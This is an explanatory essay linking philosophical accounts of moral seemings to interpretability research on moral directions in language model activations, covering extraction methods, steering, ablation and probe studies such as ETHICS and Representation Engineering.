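# Moral directions in language models as candidate moral seemings

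## What is a moral seeming, and could a language model have anything like one?

A moral seeming is a state in which a moral claim appears true to someone. Suppose a man hurts a dog only for amusement. This gratuitous cruelty strikes most people as wrong once they understand what he is doing, without their having to work it out. Similarly, Koksvik (2017) writes in *The phenomenology of intuition* that torturing the innocent for fun seems wrong to many people. Some philosophers hold that moral knowledge starts from states like these, much as knowledge of a room starts from how the room looks.

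Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also tell cruel acts from kind ones, at least in that they usually label them correctly. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside these programs that separate good acts from bad, harmful requests from harmless ones, and acceptable conduct from unacceptable. Such a pattern occurs after the program receives a description and before it produces a verdict, which is roughly when a seeming occurs in a person. The resemblance may be superficial, but judging it requires some idea of what a seeming is, and philosophers disagree about that.

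### Seeming without believing

The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have fins at their ends, pointing inwards on one line and outwards on the other, and one line looks longer. Michael Huemer, who defends the view that people know some moral truths by intuition, discusses this example in *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his book. Someone who holds a ruler to the lines gets two inches each time and stops believing that they differ, but the lines still look unequal. On Huemer's account, measuring the lines gives the person further, stronger appearances, and the person believes those instead.

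Huemer's parallel moral example is a doctor with five patients who will die without transplants, each needing a different organ, and one healthy visitor whose organs would suit them all. Some philosophers hold that the right act is always the one with the best overall consequences, which implies that the doctor should kill the visitor to save the five. Huemer reports that even they admit this seems wrong, so their considered belief conflicts with how the case seems to them.

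Huemer also considers a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander switches it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people approve of switching the trolley and disapprove of harvesting one person's organs, although both acts sacrifice one person to save five, and most have trouble explaining the difference. No theory they held beforehand would have predicted this pattern, so their seemings cannot simply echo such a theory. This is good evidence that seemings don't follow from a person's explicit moral views, but weaker evidence that they don't follow from a rule the person applies without noticing, such as one against using people as spare parts. Huemer replies that moral reasoning has to start from some moral premises, and people do not pick their first ones at random.

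A moral seeming can also persist after a person's belief has improved. In *Moral Seeming*, McGinn describes people to whom sex before marriage, or eating certain foods on certain days, might still seem wrong after they have concluded that there is nothing wrong with it. He suggests that there may be moral illusions similar to the Müller-Lyer illusion.

### What kind of state is it?

Some philosophers doubt that moral seemings are a distinct mental state. David Lewis, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, wrote that "our 'intuitions' are simply opinions." The organ case is evidence against this view, because the consequentialist believes that the doctor should kill, yet the killing still seems wrong to them.

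Huemer defines an appearance as the state a person reports with "it seems to me that". It may come from the senses, memory, introspection or thought. An intuition is an *initial, intellectual* appearance, meaning that it comes from thinking about a claim and does not depend on inference from other beliefs. One example is the appearance that it is unjust to punish someone for a crime he did not commit. The judgment that the United States should not have invaded Iraq in 2003 is not an intuition, even for people who find it obvious, because it rests on beliefs about casualties, weapons and so on. Huemer also holds that, other things being equal, it is reasonable to take things to be as they appear. A person loses this justification on learning that the seeming was unreliable.

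George Bealer puts more weight on the seeming as an event. When a student first meets one of de Morgan's laws in logic (that "not both A and B" amounts to "not A, or not B"), it seems neither true nor false. After a moment's thought, it suddenly seems true. In *A Theory of the A Priori*, Bealer (1999) treats this seeming as a conscious episode of its own basic kind, which cannot be reduced to belief or anything else. He notes that belief and seeming can each occur without the other. He believes many theorems because he has seen the proofs, though they do not seem true to him, and an intuitive principle about truth still seems right to him although he knows that it generates the Liar paradox. Bealer also holds that what we rationally intuit seems *necessary*, as if things could not be otherwise, whereas it does not seem necessary that an undermined house will fall.

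Calling a state basic leaves a good deal unexplained, and this is the complaint of Bengson (2015), in *The Intellectual Given*. John Bengson sorts mental states by what they do with their content. A hope that it will rain has a content but does not represent the world as rainy. A belief that it is raining does. A visual experience of rain goes further and *presents* the rain as falling, so that one has the impression that it is so. Intuitions, he argues, belong with the visual experience, and he lists five marks of the type:

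- A person does not consciously form the state on the basis of other states.
- It comes in degrees of clarity.
- It happens to the person, who cannot choose it.
- It inclines the person to assent.
- It makes assent look reasonable from the inside.

Bengson distinguishes these presentations from seemings because, in his view, a person can always put a seeming into words at the time, but not always a presentation. Dabbagh (2018), in *Intuiting Intuition*, sets that difference aside and applies the account to ethics, arguing that moral intuitions differ from other philosophical intuitions in content but not in kind. The word "seeming" can cover both presentations and seemings with little loss of precision.

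Elijah Chudnoff asks for something stronger than an impression of truth, which he calls presentational phenomenology. In *Intuition, Presentational Phenomenology, and Awareness of Abstract Objects*, he says an experience has it with respect to a claim when it both represents the claim as true and makes it seem as if one is aware of what makes it true. For example, when a dog stands behind a post that hides its middle, the viewer's experience represents the dog as having a middle, but the middle is out of sight. Without the post, the viewer also seems to see what makes the claim true. Chudnoff thinks intuitions have presentational phenomenology too. His best examples come from geometry, where a person who pictures a circle can seem to grasp *why* every diameter divides it symmetrically. Moral intuitions are a harder case. In the earlier *What Intuitions Are Like* (2011), he concedes that the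 intuition that one ought not to lie, other things being equal, appears to lack this quality. He replies that the awareness may be present but obscure, like a glimpse of a friend across a dim and smoky club. That is possible, but it makes presentational phenomenology the least secure feature of moral seemings.

According to a set of Harvard seminar notes, *A Virtue-Based Account of Intuitions* (2007), Ernest Sosa defines a seeming without comparing it to sight. He takes it to be a conscious attraction to assent, which is *intuitive* when considering a claim with understanding is enough to trigger it. A rational intuition must also come from a competence, which is an ability to tell true from false among similar claims by understanding alone, and to get most of them right in normal conditions. The competence requirement matters because a person raised in a prejudice may also feel drawn to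 it as soon as he considers it. Sosa accepts that prejudice and intuition can feel much alike, but he distinguishes them by where the attraction comes from.

Bengson objects that a person feels drawn to accept a claim only after it strikes her as true. He gives two cases in which one happens without the other. A scientist reads decisive evidence against his pet theory and still feels drawn to it because he badly wants it to be right, although it no longer strikes him as true. A philosopher is certain that there could not be "zombies", physical duplicates of people with no consciousness. It still strikes her that there could be, but she has lost all temptation to believe it. If both cases are possible, feeling drawn to a claim is different from its seeming true. But the evidence is introspective, and people report different things. Chudnoff finds no inclination to believe a principle of set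 theory that he knows to be false, though it still seems true to him. According to Chudnoff, Timothy Williamson does find an inclination in the same sort of case, and says that he resists it.

### Activations, directions and two kinds of model

A language model splits text into words and pieces of words, then computes how likely each possible next piece is. It computes these likelihoods in a series of steps called layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each piece of text. These lists are its activations.

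One can treat such a list as the coordinates of a point. If it held only two numbers, the point would be a place on a map, a direction would be a compass bearing, and one could ask how far north-east each place lies. The arithmetic is the same with thousands of numbers. If *h* is the list of activations for a text and *v* is a list of the same length that fixes a direction, the position of the text along that direction is

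*h · v* = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *v* has length one. A moral direction is a direction that researchers obtain by comparing the activations for examples that differ in morality, harmfulness or acceptability. The direction itself is only a scale. If anything in a model is a candidate for a moral seeming, it is the event of the activations landing far along that scale as the model processes a particular sentence.

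Developers train most language models in two stages. They first train a base model to predict text, using an enormous body of human writing. They then train it to follow instructions and give the kind of answer they prefer, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Comparing the two models helps show where a moral direction comes from. A direction already present in the base model did not come from the later training, but one that appears only after tuning may reflect what the developers chose to reward.

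### A profile to test against

The philosophical accounts disagree about the essence of a seeming, but between them they supply a list of features that one can look for.

| Feature | In a person | Nearest counterpart in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | What seems true is a moral claim, such as that gratuitous cruelty is wrong | The state varies with the moral character of what the text describes, beyond its wording or its general pleasantness |
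| Pull towards assent | The person tends to accept the claim unless something counts against it | Changing the state changes the verdict that the model goes on to give |
| Independence from considered belief | The claim can go on seeming true after the person has rejected it | The state persists when instructions or reasoning lead the model to the opposite verdict |
| Not being the product of inference | The person does not derive the claim from other claims | The state arises as the model processes the case, before it writes out any reasoning |
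| Felt presence | It is for the person as if what makes the claim true were before the mind | None that anyone knows how to test |

Bengson allows that unconscious computation may well produce an intuition, provided the person does not consciously form it on the basis of another state. So a state in a model could count as non-inferential even though everything in a model is the product of computation. The same is very likely true of everything in a brain. Written reasoning is the closest thing a model has to consciously deriving one state from another, step by step. The match is imperfect, because a model might run through something like an argument inside its layers without writing any of it.

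Independence from considered belief is hard to test in a language model because it is unclear what the model's considered beliefs are, or whether it has any. The verdict it reaches after working through a question can serve as a substitute. Bealer expects a seeming to survive disbelief, whereas Sosa says the pull to think the Müller-Lyer lines unequal dissolves once someone draws in parallels that show them to be equal. If an internal state faded as the model changed its verdict, that would therefore count heavily against its being a seeming in Bealer's sense, but less heavily against its being one in Sosa's.

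Chudnoff holds that a state without felt presence is not an intuition, whatever produced it. Bengson requires a conscious impression that the claim is true, but he thinks the further sense of being aware of an object makes no difference to whether an intuition justifies belief. Koksvik also attributes a characteristic feel to intuitions. Bealer's seemings and Sosa's attractions are conscious too, so a state that isn't conscious would not be a complete seeming on their accounts, even if felt presence is not required. Nobody can currently establish whether there is anything it is like to be a language model, so experiments can address only the narrower question of whether a model has a *functional counterpart* of a moral seeming, an internal state that plays the role in the model that a seeming plays in a person. The literature leaves room for this. Bengson remarks that functionalists, who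 define mental states by what they do, will want to define presentation in that way, and he does not object.

Correct answers alone would not settle the narrower question. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when pressed to guess, they answer reliably about what is there. Bengson imagines an intellectual version, in which someone gives the right answer about a logical principle although it does not strike her as true or false. McGinn imagines a moral version, in which a competent judge "skips the seeming stage" and goes straight to the verdict. A model could be like that. Finding an intermediate state that shapes the verdict would show that the model does not skip the stage, although it would leave open whether the state feels like anything.

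### Representing badness, and its seeming true that something is bad

The claim "the model represents this act as bad" differs in two ways from the claim "it seems to the model that this act is bad", though it is easy to infer the second from the first.

A state can differ from a moral seeming in its content. It might carry negative valence, a mark of badness in general, without attributing wrongness to any act. A toothache, for example, is bad but not morally wrong. A state with the right content can still differ from a seeming if it doesn't present that content as true. A person can imagine that whistling after dark is wicked, or read that the villagers in a story think so, without it seeming true to her. Bengson gives the example of hoping and believing, which may share a content although only belief represents it as a fact.

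This suggests comparing how a language model responds to "torturing the dog was wrong" and "torturing the dog was fine". A state that tracks how bad the act is should respond to both in much the same way, since both mention torture, whereas a counterpart of the seeming that torture is wrong should favour the first. It should do so because of what the sentences claim, since a state that merely reacted to the word "wrong" would also distinguish them. Researchers often identify moral directions by sorting a list of deeds into good and bad, but this does not by itself show which sort of state they have found.

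### Wrongness or approval?

The discussion so far does not depend on whether there are moral facts. A person who regards morality as a human invention can agree that cruelty seems wrong to her. Non-naturalist moral realists also hold that there are objective moral facts, that these are not the kind of facts science studies, and that some moral seemings make people aware of them. Huemer thinks moral claims are about irreducible, objective properties that nobody could know by observation, and *Ethical intuitionism* (2005), the book that contains his chapter, describes moral knowledge as an immediate intellectual awareness. Chudnoff says that intuitions can make people aware of abstract reality, including morality. He thinks the experience depends on an abstract object without being caused by it, though he describes this dependence only tentatively.

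People's moral intuitions often contradict one another, as Dabbagh points out, and when two of them do, at least one is false. So at most some intuitions can be contact with moral facts, and the realist needs a reason to think that the good ones are. McGinn says that wrongness seems absolute to people, even to those who argue that it is relative to culture, and that the only plausible explanation he can find is that moral reality *is* absolute. This argument looks weak, because upbringing could also explain why wrongness seems absolute. Parents and preachers rarely teach that an act is wrong only in their own culture, so a child who learned morality from them might well come to sense it as absolute whether or not it is.

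A moral direction in a language model can also be explained in two ways. One hypothesis is that the direction tracks wrongness, meaning that a text's position along it varies with whether the act described is wrong, because of some non-accidental connection between the two. The other is that it tracks approval, meaning that the position varies with the favourable and unfavourable attitudes people express in the model's training text. Examples of gratuitous cruelty can't distinguish these hypotheses, because such cruelty is wrong and nearly everyone condemns it. Cases where approval and rightness differ are more informative, such as a cruelty that a whole society once defended or a harmless practice that neighbours denounced. But researchers still have to label which of these acts were wrong, and they have only their own moral judgment to go on.

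The hypotheses may also be more compatible than they seem. If people's disapproval responds to wrongness, however imperfectly, a model that learned from disapproval might track wrongness indirectly. Critics of moral realism would deny that disapproval responds to wrongness, using debunking arguments, which explain moral attitudes without appeal to moral facts.

Whether a direction tracks wrongness is a separate question from whether it works like a seeming. Bealer describes a creature that guesses correctly about difficult necessary truths because far more intelligent beings, unknown to it, plant the guesses telepathically. The guesses are always right, but they resemble those of people with blindsight, and Bealer denies that they give the creature any evidence for what it guesses. A language model that had absorbed sound moral verdicts from human writing could be in the same position. A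 model could also have a state that closely fitted the functional part of the profile but tracked only what its sources happened to approve of, as a person's seemings may do after an unlucky upbringing.

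## How is a moral direction extracted from a model's activations?

Researchers extract a moral direction without changing the model. They run it on two sets of texts that differ in some moral respect, record the activations, and look for a direction along which the activations for the two sets separate.

Researchers first have to choose which layer of the model and which position in the text to record activations from. A model has dozens of layers, so they usually try many and keep the one that works best on examples they have set aside. Chatbot models process text from left to right, so the activations at the last word of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence. Some researchers therefore record only the last position, while others average over all positions.

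### Three procedures

Suppose the two sets are cruel sentences and kind ones. The simplest procedure, *difference in means*, averages the activations for each set and subtracts:

*v* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / ‖*m*₁ − *m*₀‖

Here *m*₁ is the average for the cruel sentences and *m*₀ is the average for the kind ones. The bars stand for the size of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so dividing by it gives *v* a size of one. The projection *h · v* classifies a new sentence with activations *h* as cruel or kind, depending on which side of the midpoint between the averages it falls.

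A *logistic-regression probe* is a small classifier that takes the activations and returns a probability that the sentence is cruel:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w · h* + *b*))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimise the sum of −log *p* over the cruel sentences and −log(1 − *p*) over the kind ones, which pushes *p* towards 1 for cruel sentences and towards 0 for kind ones. The direction is *w* / ‖*w*‖. The direction can be unstable when there are few examples. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six kinds of moral concern, each on 32 pairs of sentences. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers but only 64 examples, so many different probes could separate the examples perfectly. To test the stability of the directions, Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe on 200 random resamplings of its pairs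 and measured how far its direction moved.

The third procedure needs no labels. The *first principal component* is the direction along which the activations vary most:

*v* = the direction of size one that maximises the average of ((*h* − *m*) · *v*)²

where *m* is the average over all the texts. It will have something to do with cruelty only if cruelty is the main thing that varies among the examples. Nothing in the formula says which end is the cruel one either, so researchers still need a few labelled examples to find out. Many of them pair up texts that are alike except in the feature of interest, and look for the main component of the differences within pairs, because whatever the two texts share then cancels.

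### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two activations per sentence, and cruel sentences average (2, 4) while kind ones average (2, 1). The difference is (0, 3), and dividing it by its length, 3, gives the unit direction (0, 1). A sentence's score along this direction is its second activation. The midpoint between the averages is (2, 2.5), so a sentence that scores above 2.5 counts as cruel.

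Now suppose the first number codes sentence length, and the researcher happened to collect long cruel sentences and short kind ones. The averages become (4, 4) and (0, 1). Their difference is (4, 3), which has size 5, so the unit direction is (0.8, 0.6). The midpoint is still (2, 2.5), but it now scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 3.1. The researcher would therefore misclassify a long kind sentence at (5, 1), which scores 4.6, as cruel, and a short cruel one at (0, 4), which scores 2.4, as kind. Testing the direction on more sentences like those in the collection would not reveal the problem, because it works well on them, with averages of 5.6 and 0.6.

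A partial remedy for interfering features is to multiply the difference in means by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix within the groups. Marks and Tegmark (2023) do this in *The Geometry of Truth*, which studies directions that separate true statements from false ones. If the two numbers vary independently, this divides each entry by its variance. Suppose length has a variance of 16 within each group and the second number a variance of 1. Then (4, 3) becomes (0.25, 3), which reflects almost only cruelty. On this new scale the midpoint scores 8, the long kind sentence 4.25 and the short cruel one 12, so both sentences fall on the correct side of the midpoint.

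But the correction works here only because length varies a good deal within each group, so the collection includes some shorter cruel sentences and some longer kind ones. If length had a variance of just 0.25 within each group, the same formula would give (16, 3), a direction that mostly reflects length and is worse than the uncorrected one. The researcher needs enough short cruel sentences and long kind ones to separate cruelty from length.

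Principal component analysis can also pick up sentence length, even in the clean collection where both averages were 2 on the first number. The gap between cruel and kind gives the second number a variance of 1.5² = 2.25. If the second number has no other variance, and the first number, which tracks length, has a variance above 2.25, then the first principal component is (1, 0), which measures only length. Pairing each cruel sentence with a kind one of the same length would fix this.

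### Steering and ablation

A projection only measures the activations, so it can show that they carry information about cruelty but not whether the model uses that information. To find out, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether its output changes.

In steering they add a multiple of the direction:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* pushes the other way. With the clean direction (0, 1) and *α* = 3, a kind sentence at (2, 1) moves to (2, 4), where the average cruel sentence lies. With the faulty direction (0.8, 0.6) and *α* = 5, the average kind sentence moves from (0, 1) to (4, 4), the position of a sentence that is both cruel and long. If the model's answer changed, the researcher could not tell whether the cruelty or the length had changed it.

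Ablation removes the direction:

*h′* = *h* − (*h · v*)*v*

Ablation sets the position along *v* to zero and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. Ablating (0, 1) sends both (2, 4) and (2, 1) to (2, 0), which removes the difference between cruel and kind. Ablating (0.8, 0.6) sends a short cruel sentence at (0, 4) to (−1.92, 2.56) and a short kind one at (0, 1) to (−0.48, 0.64), so the model could still tell them apart. If a model gives the same verdict after ablation, the researchers may therefore have removed the wrong direction, or only one of several that carry the information.

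In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) gave eight instruction-tuned models a short account of a character's past conduct, and then a choice to make as that character, such as whether to return all, half or none of an accidental €30 credit. They took the difference in mean activations between accounts of good and neutral conduct. To steer the models, they added this direction to the activations for prompts in which the past conduct was neutral, scaling it to about 10% of the typical size of those activations.

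Adding the direction raised the probability of the most moral choice by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4. The effect might have come from anything favourable in the accounts, so La Cava and Tagarelli also extracted a direction from favourable events with no moral bearing. The moral direction had the stronger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons.

In seven of the eight models, the layer that La Cava and Tagarelli selected for steering was not the layer where good and neutral accounts were easiest to tell apart. The extraction procedure can produce a similar mismatch, giving a direction that classifies well but steers poorly. Marks and Tegmark extracted directions from true and false statements about cities in LLaMA-2-13B, a model from Meta, and used them to steer the model as it judged statements about Spanish words. Adding the difference in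 means to false statements moved the model 77% of the way to treating them as true, while adding the logistic-regression direction moved it only 13% of the way, although the two directions classified the statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark suggest that logistic regression tilts its direction away from interfering features to separate the examples better, so the direction no longer points along the feature itself. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, however, the figures were 58% and 55%, so the problem does not affect every model.

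Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a more extreme case with probes that predict a quantity by linear regression. They show that such a probe gives each principal component of the activations the weight

*w* = covariance with the target / (variance + *λ*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of examples and *λ* is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a component that hardly varies can get an enormous weight because of a tiny, accidental correlation with the target. When they trained probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations, the probe without a penalty made the most accurate predictions. They then took one person's value along the probe's direction and put it in place of another's, which should have moved the model's answer towards the first person's birth decade. The error was 13.7, the same as if they had done nothing. A suitable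 penalty gave a direction that cut it to 7.1. Birth years are far from ethics, but the algebra would be the same for a probe trained to predict how wrong people rate an act.

A direction that tracks wrongness accurately but doesn't affect the model's later output would lack a moral seeming's tendency to produce assent.

### What the contrast picks out

All three procedures find whatever differs most consistently, or varies most, across the texts they are given. So what a "moral direction" measures depends on which texts the researcher compared.

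| Contrast | Example | What the direction measures |
|---|---|---|
| Moral against neutral text | A driver stops to help a fallen cyclist; a driver waits for the lights to change | Moral relevance |
| Good against bad acts | Complimenting someone; murdering someone | Valence |
| Permitted against prohibited acts | Borrowing a ladder with the owner's permission; borrowing it without asking | A verdict |
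| Harmful against harmless requests | Asking for help to embezzle from an employer; asking for help to keep honest accounts | Harmfulness |

A direction for moral relevance puts sentences about rescuing a child and drowning one at the same end, because both differ from a neutral sentence about the child's lunch. A direction for valence puts them at opposite ends, but it may also put a sentence about a painful illness near the one about drowning.

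The cyclist and embezzlement examples are modeled on ones that *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses to illustrate such contrasts. The paper also extracts a direction for the model's own verdict by comparing activations just before the model approves of something with activations just before it disapproves. It compares only cases with the same correct answer, so the direction should track the verdict the model is about to give rather than the example's label.

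These contrasts yield different directions in practice. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the harmfulness direction lies in the space spanned by the moral-against-neutral directions. On a scale where 1 would mean all of it, the overlap was 0.18 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and larger in another model, OLMo-3. Even a single kind of contrast can give different directions with different texts. The *cosine* of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In OLMo-3, the direction from all the moral sources pooled had a cosine of 0.53 with the moral-against-neutral direction from fables and 0.36 with the one from everyday statements.

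The extracted direction depends on the comparison set as much as on the moral examples. The probes in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* compare sentences about care, fairness, loyalty and so on with neutral sentences, so each direction can include whatever all moral content has in common. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead build directions that separate each of these concerns from the others, which tends to remove the common part and leave what is distinctive about each concern.

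### The first moral directions

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues reported a moral direction in BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. They put 54 verbs, including "murder", "steal", "dream" and "compliment", into questions such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?". A version of BERT adapted to represent whole sentences turned each question into a list of numbers. They averaged the lists for each verb and took the first principal component of these averages as the moral direction.

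This component accounted for 25.64% of the variance, which the researchers acknowledge is fairly low. It nevertheless ran from killing at one end to greeting and complimenting at the other. To compare it with human opinion, the researchers asked 29 people at a German university and 234 people online from ten countries 117 yes-or-no questions about what one should do. The correlations between BERT's scores and the proportions answering yes were 0.78 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement.

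The scores depended on more than the verb. They were scaled so that killing people, the worst item, scored −1. On this scale, killing time scored 0.4, helping scored 0.5 and helping a thief scored −0.2. Some scores differed greatly from people's judgments. Eating meat scored −0.6, although the university group was evenly split and most people in the online group approved. In a separate test on 966 pairs of statements, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, the more acceptable statement scored higher 84.16% of the time.

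The method used no labels, but the choice of verbs supplied some of the information that labels would have provided. Most of the 54 verbs came from sets of good and bad actions that an earlier automatic method had identified. When Schramowski and colleagues repeated the analysis with random verbs, the first component accounted for only 14.73% of the variance on average, and its correlation with human answers was moderate at best. Moral differences were therefore not dominant enough in BERT to emerge from just any list of verbs.

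The human comparison also measures agreement with people's opinions, so a direction that tracked wrongness and one that tracked approval could both have scored well on it. Schramowski and colleagues say that the direction reflects the norms of the unknown people who wrote the training text, and that such models do not show what is actually right or wrong.

They also used the direction to filter the output of another model, GPT-2. Before GPT-2 added each word, they scored the sentence so far with each likely next word added and discarded words that brought the score below a threshold. For prompts that were already toxic, the strictest filter reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 71% to 29%. The filter doesn't change GPT-2's activations, so it isn't steering, and its success isn't evidence that either model uses the direction itself.

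Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, applied principal component analysis to the outputs of text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns texts into lists of numbers. They tested it on the utilitarian part of ETHICS, a collection of everyday scenarios that paid workers wrote and ranked. Each item asks which of two scenarios is more pleasant, for instance buying a toothbrush with soft bristles or one whose bristles hurt the gums. A single component got 73.7% right, where guessing would get 50%. They used labels only to find out which end of the component corresponded to more pleasant scenarios. BERT-large, trained on the labelled examples, got 74.6%.

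That result came from the difference between the two scenarios in each pair, and single scenarios gave at most 68.4%. A later version, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024), reports 73.9% from single scenarios with no question or instruction added. In both cases, one direction that nobody had trained for the purpose did nearly as well as a model trained on thousands of examples. But this is a direction for wellbeing, and calling it moral would require a further argument, since a toothbrush that hurts is unpleasant but not wrong.

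In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues (2023) turned these techniques into a general method and extended them to instruction-tuned chat models. They prompt a model to consider the amount of some concept in a text, and end the prompt just before the answer ("The amount of morality is"). They record the activations at that point, compute the differences in activations between pairs of texts, and take the first principal component of those differences as the direction. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. The directions classified texts with 81.0% accuracy for utility, 85.0% for morality and 72.5% for power (how much power a scenario gives someone).

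In the utility experiment, accuracy fell sharply when Zou and colleagues left out the question. The activations may therefore reflect an answer the model is preparing rather than anything that happens when it merely processes the case, which raises a doubt about treating such a state as a seeming. Freire and colleagues obtained 73.9% accuracy from scenarios alone, which eases the doubt somewhat, but only for pleasantness and in a different model.

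Zou and colleagues also insisted on testing a direction by intervention. They compared several ways of extracting a utility direction from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They steered the model with each direction as it continued half-finished scenarios, and used a separate classifier to check whether the continuations became more positive. They also ablated each direction and measured how much accuracy fell. Logistic regression gave the most accurate reading but had little or no effect on steering, while difference in means did best across reading, steering and ablation combined.

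For morality and power, "Representation Engineering" went beyond adding a fixed direction and trained small additions to the model's weights that shifted its activations. The models then played text-based games that count immoral acts. LLaMA-2-Chat-7B had an immorality score of 100.2 without intervention, 110.0 when pushed towards immorality and 93.5 when pushed away from it. In the 13B model, pushing towards immorality made almost no difference (97.6 against 96.6), while pushing away lowered the score to 92.4.

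Finally, they used an immorality direction to monitor a model word by word as it wrote. The reading rose when the text turned to threatening children with a firearm. It also rose at the words "use the gun" in harmless passages, which they suggest may be because the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour.

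## Do moral probes detect moral content or only wording?

Moral probes may react to words associated with wrongdoing rather than to wrongdoing itself, as when the immorality reading rose at "use the gun" in harmless passages. Descriptions of murder, theft and betrayal use distinctive words, so a probe that reacted only to those words would still sort most lists of good and bad deeds correctly. An internal state that tracked only those words would lack the content of a moral seeming, because it would respond to "kill" whether the text was about killing a neighbour or an engine.

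### What high accuracy leaves open

A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word.

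*Selectivity* is the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A more complex probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, which most research on moral directions uses.

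Control tasks are less useful for checking whether a probe detects only wording. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. They also test whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels, not which regularity it learned from the real ones. A probe that had learned sentence length instead of cruelty, as in the earlier worked example, could therefore still appear highly selective.

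A *lexical baseline* is a better check. Researchers train a simple classifier on the words of the texts instead of the model's activations, then compare its accuracy with the probe's. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security* for probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the collections they were trained on, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%.

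On two collections of harmful requests that were not in their training data, the probes detected at most 43%, and in some cases fewer than 1%. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of requests while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, the figure rose to 83% to 100%. The probes had largely learned the style in which people write harmful test requests.

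These failures show what the probes learned, but the models' activations may contain better directions. Wang and colleagues took the harmful and harmless requests from different collections, so any difference between the collections could have contributed to the direction.

### The ETHICS benchmark

Much of the work on moral probes uses ETHICS, the dataset the toothbrush example came from. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues described it in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). It has more than 130,000 examples in five tasks, named after justice, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. They left out moral dilemmas and dropped examples when the people checking the labels disagreed too much.

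They also tried to limit verbal cues. Many examples come in pairs that differ by a few words but have different labels, such as holding a lift door for a running man and pressing the button to close it. To make a harder test set, they repeatedly trained two small language models on part of the data and kept the examples these models got most wrong.

On the ordinary commonsense test, a classifier that averaged word vectors, ignoring word order, got 62.9% right, where guessing would get 50%. BERT-base, trained on the task, got 86.5%, but only 48.7% on the harder set. Some of that drop is due to how the harder set was filtered, which removed examples that models like BERT find easy. RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, fell from 90.4% to 63.4%. Irrelevant words could also change a verdict. BERT-base gave a 55% probability that it was clearly wrong to advise "Lauren" to be sterilised "to improve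 the gene pool", and 46% when her name was "Ruth".

### Probes for five ethical theories

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) used ETHICS to test whether models represent these ethical frameworks separately or reduce them all to acceptability. They studied six models with between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For each framework, they trained a logistic-regression probe at every layer on the activations at the end of a prompt that asked for answer A or B.

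In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, the probes reached 95% accuracy on virtue and 84% on utilitarianism. Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other four tasks, at a layer about 65% of the way through the model. The deontology probe got 67% on virtue, and the commonsense probe got 51% on justice, which is close to chance. The probes remained confident when they were wrong. The average gap between confidence and accuracy could exceed 0.4. For comparison, a probe that is 95% confident but right half the time has a gap of 0.45.

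Xu and colleagues argue that this uneven transfer rules out a single good-bad dimension. They also take it as evidence that the probes don't rely on surface cues, since generic cues would transfer evenly. But cues specific to each task would also transfer badly, and the tasks differ in both their questions and what their labels mean.

| Task | What the ETHICS label records | Question that Xu and colleagues asked |
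|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | Is this scenario just? |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable | Should this scenario occur? |
| Virtue | Whether a character trait fits the behaviour | Does this behavior reflect this trait? |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant | Which is preferable? |
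| Commonsense | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong | Is this morally acceptable? |

The virtue label records whether a trait word fits an act, not whether the act is good. The correct answer is yes both when "polite" describes a man who holds the lift and when "rude" describes a man who closes it. A commonsense probe could therefore track wrongness perfectly and still fail this task.

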